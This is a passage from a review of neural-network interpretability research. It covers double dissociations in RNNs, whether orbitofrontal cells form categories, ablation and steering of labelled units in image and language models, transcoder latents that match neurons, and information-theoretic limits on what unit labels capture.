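Driscoll and colleagues concluded that Tanh networks have clusters that don't line up with the units. Their evidence was that similar periods of different tasks still had similar patterns of variance across the units. This shows that the networks treat some task periods alike, but it doesn't identify the directions each computation uses or show that one can remove a computation without harming the others.

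Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by removing sets of directions. They trained Softplus and Tanh networks on 11 of the tasks and looked for a double dissociation between Anti and DM 1. In a double dissociation, removing one part harms task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. Their index is

DDI = min(drop in A without part A, drop in B without part B) − max(drop in B without part A, drop in A without part B)

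with negative results set to 0. For example, suppose that removing part A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while removing part B lowers it by 0.50 on task B and 0.13 on task A. The index is 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. An index of 0 can mean that the lesions did nothing, or that they did at least as much damage to the wrong task.

The researchers chose the two parts in four ways. They ranked units by FTV, searched for a better selection of units, rotated the activity space, or applied a general linear transformation, which can also stretch and skew the space. For the last three methods, they trained the selection or transformation so that each part contained enough information to perform its own task. They then removed each part at every time step and tested the network on new trials.

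| Parts consist of | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Units chosen by a search | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Directions at right angles, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle, after a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the Tanh networks, 30% of units counted as specialized (an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5), compared with 74% in the Softplus networks. Removing the most specialized Tanh units did not produce a dissociation, because it did too much harm to the task they were not specialized for. Removing certain directions did produce one, although every unit may contribute to those directions. For the Tanh networks, "used for the Anti task" is therefore a better label for a set of directions than for any group of units.

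Saha and colleagues tested the objection that a flexible enough transformation might separate any two tasks. For pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, such as DM 1 and its delayed version, the index never rose above about 0.05, even with the best settings. In Tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on context, trained linear transformations reached an average of 0.26. The average was 0.001 for random transformations that stretched the space equally and 0.01 for transformations trained on shuffled answers.

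These controls make it unlikely that the method itself creates the separation. But the 0.47 for Tanh networks matches the highest result among all the linear settings the researchers tried, so it may be somewhat too high, for the same reason that selectivity shrinks on new trials. A rotation is also not always enough. In the networks that judged motion or colour, the index stayed near zero for both units and rotations, and only the general linear transformations separated the two judgements.

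Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image classifier, using pictures of the same scenes in different artistic styles. They split the numbers in one of its layers into a "style" part and a "content" part, then compared how often an image's nearest neighbours in each part shared its style. When each part was a set of units, neighbours in the style part shared the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content part. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear transformation. They didn't remove the parts in this case, so the result shows where the information can be found but not whether the classifier uses it separately.

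### Mixed cells and category-free populations

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about whether populations of cells are "categorical" or "category-free". People often confuse this with the distinction between pure and mixed selectivity, which Onken and colleagues point out is a property of single cells, not populations.

Suppose each cell in the juice experiment responds to a weighted sum of two offers:

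r = wA · (value of juice A) + wB · (value of juice B)

If half the cells have the weights (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), every cell is pure and the population is categorical. If half have (1, 1) and the other half (1, −1), every cell is mixed, but the population is still categorical, because one class responds to the total value and the other to the difference. If the weights take every ratio equally often, the population is category-free. Finding mixed cells therefore doesn't show that a population is category-free, although every category-free population must contain them.

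A cell that responds to the value of an offer may nonlinearly combine the type of juice, the amount, the probability of getting it and the delay. If many cells combine these in the same way, "value cell" is still a good name for the class.

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues say in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* that it remains unclear how best to design experiments and analyse data to test for mixed selectivity. Some of the difficulty comes from noise. Yang and colleagues computed FTV for recordings from monkeys that judged either the motion or the colour of moving dots, and found one broad hump instead of separate peaks. But noise can hide specialists, because it adds to the measured variance in both tasks and so moves their FTV towards 0. If a cell's true task variances are 4 and 0, and noise adds 2 to each, its FTV falls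 from 1 to 0.5.

The researchers reduced this problem by combining the experiment's 36 conditions into four. They also found that training networks on the tasks one after another, while protecting what they had already learned, produced a hump much like the monkeys', whereas training on all the tasks at once had produced separate groups. So if the monkeys' cells really are category-free for these tasks, the reason may be how the animals learned the tasks.

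### The nearest-neighbour test

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland introduced a test for categories in 2014 that doesn't require researchers to name any variables first. It asks whether each cell's response profile is unusually similar to those of a few other cells, as it should be if the cells form groups. As Onken and colleagues describe it, the test has five steps:

1. List each cell's activity at every moment of every type of trial.
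2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to reduce each list to a few numbers. Each cell is now a point in a space with a few dimensions.
3. Find the cells whose points lie at the smallest angles to a given cell's point, and average those angles. Do this for every cell and take the median.
4. Do the same for many sets of random points.
5. Compute (random median − real median) / random median.

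An index near 0 means that cells are no closer to their neighbours than random points are. If the median angle is 30 degrees for random points and 10 degrees for real cells, the index is 0.67. Raposo and colleagues used the test to argue that cells in the rat posterior parietal cortex, which helps combine information for decisions, do not fall into distinct categories.

A high index doesn't prove that cells form separate groups. Suppose 1,000 cells lie evenly along a closed curve that winds through eight dimensions and is 1,000 degrees long. Each cell's nearest neighbour is 1 degree away. For 1,000 random points in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour is typically more than 25 degrees away. The index is above 0.95, although there is no gap along the curve. The test shows that cells are not spread out at random, but researchers need a further test to show that they form groups.

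### Two findings in the orbitofrontal cortex

There is evidence both for and against distinct classes of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active during economic choices. Onken and colleagues concluded that the cells do fall into classes in monkeys choosing between two juices. They scaled every response to the same size, so that only its pattern across types of trial mattered, and then grouped the responses with a version of k-means. They looked for variables that matched the clusters only after forming them.

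Scaling makes weak responses look as clear as strong ones, so the researchers first excluded every response that did not differ between types of trial at p < 0.001. They ran at most about 8,000 of these tests, so only about eight of the 2,047 responses that passed should have done so by chance. The result therefore describes only the responses that clearly differed between types of trial.

The clusters were much clearer than in simulated data without categories, and they disappeared when the researchers shuffled the responses within each type of trial. The nearest-neighbour test gave an index of 0.67. The four variables that best matched the clusters were the same four that earlier studies had found: the value of each of the two juices on offer, the value of the chosen juice and which juice the monkey chose. But the closest match overall used only two variables, the value of juice A when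 chosen and the value of juice B when chosen. Onken and colleagues think their method tends to favour small numbers of variables, partly because the variables are correlated. The cells may fall into classes even though it is uncertain how many classes there are and what to call them.

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020). Their monkeys saw an offer of up to eight drops of juice and could accept it by keeping their eyes still for several seconds, or reject it by looking away. The researchers estimated how strongly each unit's firing depended on the size of the offer, the monkey's choice and the reward the monkey could expect given that choice.

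The researchers found no statistical evidence that units preferred a single variable. The units' weights for a variable did not differ significantly from a bell curve. If units specialized in one variable, most would have a weight near zero for that variable and a few would have a large one. Units also encoded two or more variables about as often as expected if each unit's weights were independent. The data included some multi-units, but the single cells alone gave similar results.

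| | Onken and colleagues | Kimmel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey's decision | Which of two juices to take | Whether to work for one offer of juice |
| Recordings | 1,008 cells | 68 units in one monkey, 342 in the other |
| What they compared | Responses of a cell in one time window | Weights of a unit, estimated from different parts of the trial |
| Variables chosen in advance | No | Yes: offer size, choice and expected reward |
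| Main evidence | Clear clusters, and an index of 0.67 | Weights close to a bell curve, and independent of one another |
| Conclusion | Categorical | No sign of specialized units |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers treated time differently. Kimmel and colleagues estimated the weight for offer size from the first half-second after the offer, and the weights for choice and expected reward from the period after that. A cell that signals the offer early in the trial and the choice later therefore counts as mixed. Onken and colleagues analysed each time window separately, so the same cell could contribute a pure "offer" response in one window and a pure "choice" response in another.

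The tasks may also matter, because two kinds of juice give the brain a reason to have separate cells for each, whereas Kimmel and colleagues offered only one reward at a time. A bell curve along variables chosen in advance is also weak evidence against classes, because classes that depend on other variables can overlap along the chosen ones and look like one continuous cloud. Onken and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study by Blanchard and colleagues, which had also concluded that orbitofrontal cells are category-free, and it could also apply to Kimmel and colleagues' result. Applying both methods to both sets of recordings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis.

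Even without specialized units, Kimmel and colleagues could separate the variables in the population. The weights for different variables were at most modestly correlated across units, so a downstream cell with the right input weights could recover mostly one variable. As in the Tanh networks, one could label directions clearly even though one could not label the units.

### One region or the whole cortex

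Whether units fall into classes can also depend on the size of the population. Within single regions, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* reports distinct groups in a few sensory areas. When the researchers analyzed the whole cortex together, using more than 14,000 units from 43 regions recorded during the same task, they found that selectivity was categorical and followed the anatomical connections between regions.

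Both results can be true because regions receive different inputs. If a researcher pools cells from a visual region and a movement region, they may form two clear clusters even if the cells within each region vary continuously. We could then infer from the label "visual cell" which region a cell probably belongs to, but little about how it differs from its neighbours.

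## Whether labelled neurons do the network's work

A "bed" neuron is active when an image shows a bed, but the network may not need it to recognize bedrooms. Researchers test this by removing neurons and measuring how much performance drops, or by estimating how much each neuron contributes to an output. Early tests on image classifiers suggested that the most selective neurons mattered no more than the others. More recent work on language models has found small sets of neurons that largely determine the output on particular tasks. Many of the directions that transcoders learn are also close to single neurons.

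### Selective units and damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from removing it. They used three image classifiers:

- a network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits
- an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
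- a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet

Researchers scored each unit with the class selectivity index, set its activation to zero for every test image, and recorded how much the network's error grew.

Removing selective units did little or no more damage than removing others. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. Mutual information, which also takes into account information a unit carries about several classes, predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

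Morcos and colleagues also found evidence that networks that rely heavily on single units tend to do worse on new images. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. They also compared 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The five that did best on new images tolerated losing units better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that studying them may be misleading.

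However, class selectivity is a narrow measure. Six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit that outputs 10 for every animal and 0 for everything else is a perfect animal detector, but its class selectivity is only (10 − 5.56)/(10 + 5.56) ≈ 0.29. So a clear label can fit a unit with low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features other than classes, so their result may not apply to units with labels such as "wheel" or "fur".

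### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show most of the damage from removing a unit. They removed units one at a time from two kinds of image classifier and measured accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene responded most to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

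Judging a unit by the class that loses the most accuracy when it is removed can exaggerate the damage, because some class will do worst by chance. Suppose that removing a unit changes the result for 4% of images at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 200 test images per class, as in this experiment, the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed, and one caused a drop of 50. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the damage.

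Removing the units with the highest class selectivity also tended to do the most damage to a single class. Both results can be true, since a unit may matter greatly to one class and little to the other 364.

Selectivity is still an unreliable guide to which class will be most affected when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each class, or from how well its activity matched each concept in Network Dissection. On two networks that the model had not seen, it was right for 38 to 39% of units, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021) also found only a weak link between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance for that class. Units were rarely most important for the class they were most selective for.

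Removing one unit may also not reveal its importance if another unit does the same job. If two units both detect beds and the network needs only one, removing either one alone won't change the network's output, but removing both will. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that several units in a network can represent the same feature. It also reports that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none.

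Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference. Each class therefore depended heavily on a few units. But the researchers chose those units by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels, so the experiment doesn't show that the labels would have identified them.

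### Training networks to be less selective

Even a perfect removal experiment can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network developed with those units present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = classification error − α · average class selectivity

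A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, starting from different random weights.

| Network | Training images | Average class selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
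| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three kinds of network. In ResNet18, even the smallest α tested reduced accuracy, and a large α reduced it to about 25%. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that lower selectivity also made networks more robust to naturally corrupted images.

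A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. In most layers, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, but in the last two convolutional layers they stayed about as selective as before. Near the output, the networks may therefore have kept class information in combinations of units while reducing it in single units.

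These experiments show that image classifiers can work well without highly class-selective units. They provide less evidence about ordinary networks, which may depend on the selective units they have even if training could have produced a network without them. Like the 2018 study, they concern selectivity for whole classes. A network that recognizes buses without a bus unit could still use units for wheels and windows.

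### Whether a neuron's own axis is special

The damage from removing a neuron is more informative if the neuron's axis matters more than other directions in activation space. Applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately creates a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee that they will.

In their 2017 account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues describe a test of whether neurons' axes are unusually interpretable. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original units, and labelled the new axes in the usual way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

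A rotation loses no information, and a network can learn to use the rotated layer. When the researchers rotated a layer and retrained the layers above it from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. A layer can therefore lose most of its interpretable units and remain almost as useful.

This is good evidence against the idea that any direction is as easy to label as a neuron. It is weaker evidence against the view that features have their own directions, because a random direction is unlikely to match any of them. In 256 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. To compare neurons with the best directions, researchers need a method that searches for good ones.

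Neurons' axes also matter more to the network's output than random axes do. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer, removed one of the new axes and reversed the rotation. This reduced performance on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did.

How much individual neurons differ from other directions in activation space depends partly on training. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of interpretable units in an AlexNet while slightly raising its accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization also lowered class selectivity.

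### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons are enough to produce a particular behaviour in a language model. They used a standard test of subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has", with another noun standing between the subject and the verb. The test has four sentence patterns, and its sentences come in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 others to test them. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb to the incorrect one in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words.

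A circuit here is a set of units, counted separately at each position in the text. The researchers tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B by setting units to their average activations and measuring the score:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with no units) / (score of the full model − score with no units)

completeness = (score without the circuit − score with no units) / (score of the full model − score with no units)

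"No units" means that every unit of the kind under study is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the units outside it can't do the task. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with no units scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6 and the units outside it score 1.2, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

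The size of the smallest circuit depends on what counts as a unit. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's outputs, whereas Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations, where the basis is privileged, and found circuits about 100 times smaller at similar levels of faithfulness and completeness. Much of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders in earlier work may therefore have come from comparing them with MLP outputs rather than neuron activations.

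The rest of the gap came from how researchers choose the units. Removing every neuron in turn would take too long, so they estimate each one's contribution:

attribution = (activation on the sentence − activation on its partner) × (change in score per unit of activation)

The second factor can change as the activation changes. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two activations, but the result can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which fixes parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern, at their values for the given sentence. This makes the rest of the network easier to trace.

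RelP also corrects a form of double counting. Each neuron in these MLPs multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If the quantities are 2 and 3, setting either to zero removes the whole product of 6, so if each received full credit, the total would be 12. RelP gives each half of that credit, which brings the total back to 6.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. Two Gemma 2 models showed similar patterns. The attention blocks kept running normally throughout the test, so the neurons are not the whole mechanism.

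### Whether the labels fit the circuit

Finding a small circuit shows that certain neurons matter for a task, but not that their labels are right. Arora and colleagues looked up the automatic descriptions that Choi and colleagues wrote for the neurons in one agreement circuit, and read the texts that activated those neurons most. One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic label began "words indicating qualities or categories". Another had strong negative activations on English plural subjects, such as "they", but its label for negative activations was about direct references to objects or concepts.

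Someone who searched the automatic labels for "plural" could therefore have missed neurons that the model uses for agreement. The manual readings seem more useful, but the researchers knew that the task was about singular and plural, which may have made grammatical number easier for them to see in the examples. A fairer check would be to have people who don't know the task label the same neurons.

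Labels were more helpful in a second case. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a model could first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution, picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had found the same six categories in a different model, using a kind of transcoder that can write to several layers.

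Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying the activations of all its neurons by a chosen number, a technique known as steering. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted their names, but steering the "state" group did not change it.

They also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 questions of this kind. By scaling its activation between 0 and 2 times the normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. The neuron's automatic label was the word "is" when referring to state capitals. That label describes when the neuron is active, but not that it makes the model more likely to name a capital.

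This is better evidence for labels than a list of top examples, because the researchers used the labels to predict what steering would do. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their labels made sense. They also chose a separate steering strength for each group. Steering random groups of the same size from the other 234 neurons would show how much the effects depend on choosing neurons by their labels.

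### Transcoder latents that match neurons

If the direction view is right, a transcoder should find directions that differ from those of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. If a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate units, a strongly active neuron, like a transcoder latent, reads roughly one direction from the MLP's input and writes another to its output.

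They call a latent a "neuron feature" if both its directions are close to those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions at this point in the network, typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance. In most of the transcoders, these latents also formed a distinct cluster. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a match can be far from exact.

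The table gives results for some of the transcoders, in a layer two-thirds of the way through each model and with the threshold at 0.6.

| Model | Share of latents that match a neuron | Share of latent activations from matching latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% |
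| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Matching latents are a minority, but they account for over half of all activations in most of these transcoders because each is active much more often than the average latent. By a stricter measure, with a threshold of 0.7 and averaged over the second half of each model, the share was smaller, ranging from 14% to 59% and exceeding half in 7 of the 13 transcoders.

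Matches were scarcer in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half from the middle onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. The pattern did not hold in Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, where the share was higher in the first half of the layers than in the second.

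### Stability and effects of the matches

Latents that matched neurons were also more stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, using the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. With about 262,000 latents, roughly 89% of those that matched a neuron had a close counterpart in the other transcoder, compared with about 3% of the rest. This difference could explain much of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in sparse autoencoders, though Shabalin and Piotrowski tested mainly transcoders.

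But the result depends on the type of transcoder. The figures above are for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents active. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same size, where each latent has its own threshold, about 67,000 latents recurred but only about 13,000 matched a neuron, so at least four-fifths of the recurring latents did not match one. These latents are good candidates for stable directions that are not neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what they represent.

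They also compared how a small change in the input affects the MLP and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The latents that matched neurons scored the same on their own, while the rest scored about 0.05. This suggests that the other latents help reproduce the layer's output without following the steps the layer uses to compute it.

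An example from arithmetic shows why removing latents can be hard to interpret. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting these to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same part of the layer's output. Of these, 63 write in a direction close to that of one of the neurons, and the other 24 are less closely aligned.

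| Latents removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less aligned latents | No noticeable change |
| The 63 closely aligned latents | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Removing the 24 latents together with the other 63 did much more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may back up part of the information that the 63 carry, like the second of two bed detectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead take the 24 latents' lack of effect on their own as a sign that they are artifacts of training.

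The reason transcoders copy neurons is also unclear. It may be that neurons in late layers often stand for features, or that a transcoder has to imitate an MLP made of neurons, so copying the most active ones reduces its error whether or not each has a single meaning. Starting a transcoder's latents at neurons' directions instead of random ones raised the share of latents whose reading direction was close to a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with little effect on how well the transcoder reproduced the layer. The number of matches therefore depends partly on how researchers train the transcoder.

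### What transcoders add

Transcoders still reproduce a layer's output more accurately than a small number of neurons can. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder, but changed the model's predictions less. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to reproduce a layer's output, so the comparison favours neurons.

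Transcoders were better than neurons at representing narrow concepts. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the single neuron or latent that best detected each one. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the chosen neuron. But on 113 broader tasks, such as classifying sentiment or recognizing computer code, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best latent in every model tested.

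This fits the view that networks dedicate neurons only to more common or important features and store rare ones in superposition. But the advantage for phrases also depended on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder trained with a special method, 2.6% for an ordinary one and 0.6% for neurons. A language model that has many more neurons, but uses only some of them for any given word, reached 20.1% without a transcoder. Having more neurons may therefore reduce the need for features to share them.

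Combining neurons can also give a clearer label in late layers. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 became active. The transcoder had latents that responded specifically to red, each combining two to four neurons. Separate labels for the three neurons would have listed several meanings each, without showing that their combination represented red.

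## Whether a label captures all the information a unit carries

A label can be correct but incomplete. A unit's activation may depend on a second feature as reliably as on the labeled one, or on a combination of features that is not apparent from any one of them. Information theory can measure what a label leaves out, but the result depends on choices that researchers have to make and report.

### Mutual information

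Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The mutual information between a feature *X* and an activation *r* is the number of bits by which knowing *r* reduces uncertainty about *X*:

I(X; r) = H(X) − H(X | r)

Here H(X | r) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know the activation.

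Suppose *A* and *B* are independent features, each present in half of all inputs, and two units respond to them as follows.

| A | B | First unit: r = 2A + B | Second unit: r = A exclusive-or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Each output of the first unit identifies one combination of *A* and *B*, so the unit carries 2 bits. Every input that puts the output in the top half of its range has *A*, so a researcher would probably label the unit "A". That label accounts for only 1 of the 2 bits, but it explains 80% of the variance, because the term 2A contributes a variance of 1 and *B* contributes 0.25. The two measures differ because *B* changes the output as reliably as *A* does, but by a smaller amount.

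The second unit outputs 1 for half of the inputs with *A* and half of those without it, so it carries no information about *A* alone, and the same is true of *B*. Yet it carries 1 bit about the pair, because its output shows whether *A* and *B* differ. A screen that tests one feature at a time would exclude this unit as unselective, just as the usual averages hid the task information in monkey prefrontal cells. "A and B differ" would be a perfect label, but finding it requires testing the two features together.

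### Precision and noise

Both of these units have only a few possible outputs. Most artificial neurons output numbers with many decimal places, and without noise every digit can depend on the input. Suppose r = 2A + 0.01B. The output carries 1 bit if we round it to one decimal place and 2 bits if we keep two decimal places.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) examines the mutual information between the input and a layer in networks that have no noise and a strictly increasing activation function, such as tanh. If the inputs vary continuously, this information is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite set, it equals their entropy for almost any weights, whatever the network has learned. In one example with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value was always 12 bits. Earlier researchers had seen the information fall during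 training because they sorted activations into bins, and inputs of the same class had moved into the same bins.

The same reasoning applies to a single unit that gives every input a slightly different output. A label that names a yes-or-no feature can account for at most 1 of 12 bits, or about 8%. A bit count is therefore useful only with a stated precision. That precision can also be too coarse. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that the estimate falls close to zero if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations.

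Some networks have a natural precision. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes exact mutual information in networks that store their activations as low-precision numbers. A unit with 256 possible values can carry at most 8 bits. In a brain, a cell's variation from trial to trial limits how finely anyone can read its firing rate.

For other networks, researchers can add noise. Goldfeld and colleagues show that a noisy neuron's information about the input is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters of outputs that remain distinguishable. In their example, a neuron receives one of four inputs, three from one class and one from another. If all four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the neuron carries 2 bits. If training pushes the three outputs from the same class together, it carries about 0.81 bits.

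A researcher can base the amount of noise on how much a network tolerates. Networks that Goldfeld and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The number rose to 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. These networks evidently did not need differences in activation much smaller than 0.1, so a researcher has some reason to ignore them. But these networks were trained with the noise, and a network trained without it might rely on finer differences.

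### Redundancy and synergy

What a unit adds also depends on what other units already carry. Conditional mutual information measures how much *r* tells us about *X* when we already know *Y*:

I(X; r | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | r, Y)

Suppose *A* and *B* are independent fair bits. If two units both output *A*, they are redundant, because each carries 1 bit about *A* and the second adds nothing to the first. If one unit outputs *B* and another outputs *A* exclusive-or *B*, they are synergistic, because neither carries any information about *A* by itself but together they determine it exactly. The difference I(X; r | Y) − I(X; r) is −1 bit for the redundant pair and +1 bit for the synergistic pair.

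A list of labels for single units can therefore count the same information twice and miss other information altogether. In the image classifier that Klindt and colleagues studied, they split 256 neurons into the half with the most similar top images and the half with the least similar ones, then formed 128 clusters from each half. The clusters from the two halves were about equally interpretable. So neurons that are hard to label individually can still carry clear features jointly. (Klindt and colleagues call it "feature synergy" when a combination is easier to interpret than its parts, but they measured how alike the images looked, not bits.)

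### Phrases that the top examples leave out

Shabalin and Piotrowski's search for two-word phrases in language models shows how much a label based on top examples can miss. For each phrase, they trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. Half of the 3,200 text samples per phrase contained the phrase, and the rest contained only one of its words, so a neuron that responded only to "security" could not fully separate "social security" from the other samples.

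The measure of success was AUC, the area under an ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Probes on neurons in Gemma 3 4B reached a mean AUC of 0.988, although the best single neuron's top text contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases.

These two figures probably come from different probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't state how many neurons their probes used to reach 0.988, but their results for each of the first six layers fit eight-neuron probes much better than single-neuron ones.

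| Model | AUC, one neuron | AUC, eight neurons | AUC, one transcoder latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 to 0.891 | 0.982 to 0.991 | 0.964 to 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.946 to 0.960 | 0.990 to 0.995 | 0.977 to 0.992 |

Comparing 0.988 with 0.0% therefore exaggerates the contrast. But even one neuron did far better than chance, so its activation carried information about a phrase that did not appear in its top examples.

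Suppose a neuron outputs 3 at "social security", 1 at either word without the other, and 10 at the names of tax forms. None of the samples mentions a tax form, so the neuron's output would perfectly separate the samples with the phrase from those with only one of the words. But the examples that activate the neuron most would all mention tax forms, so "tax forms" would be a reasonable label, even though it leaves out the response to "social security".

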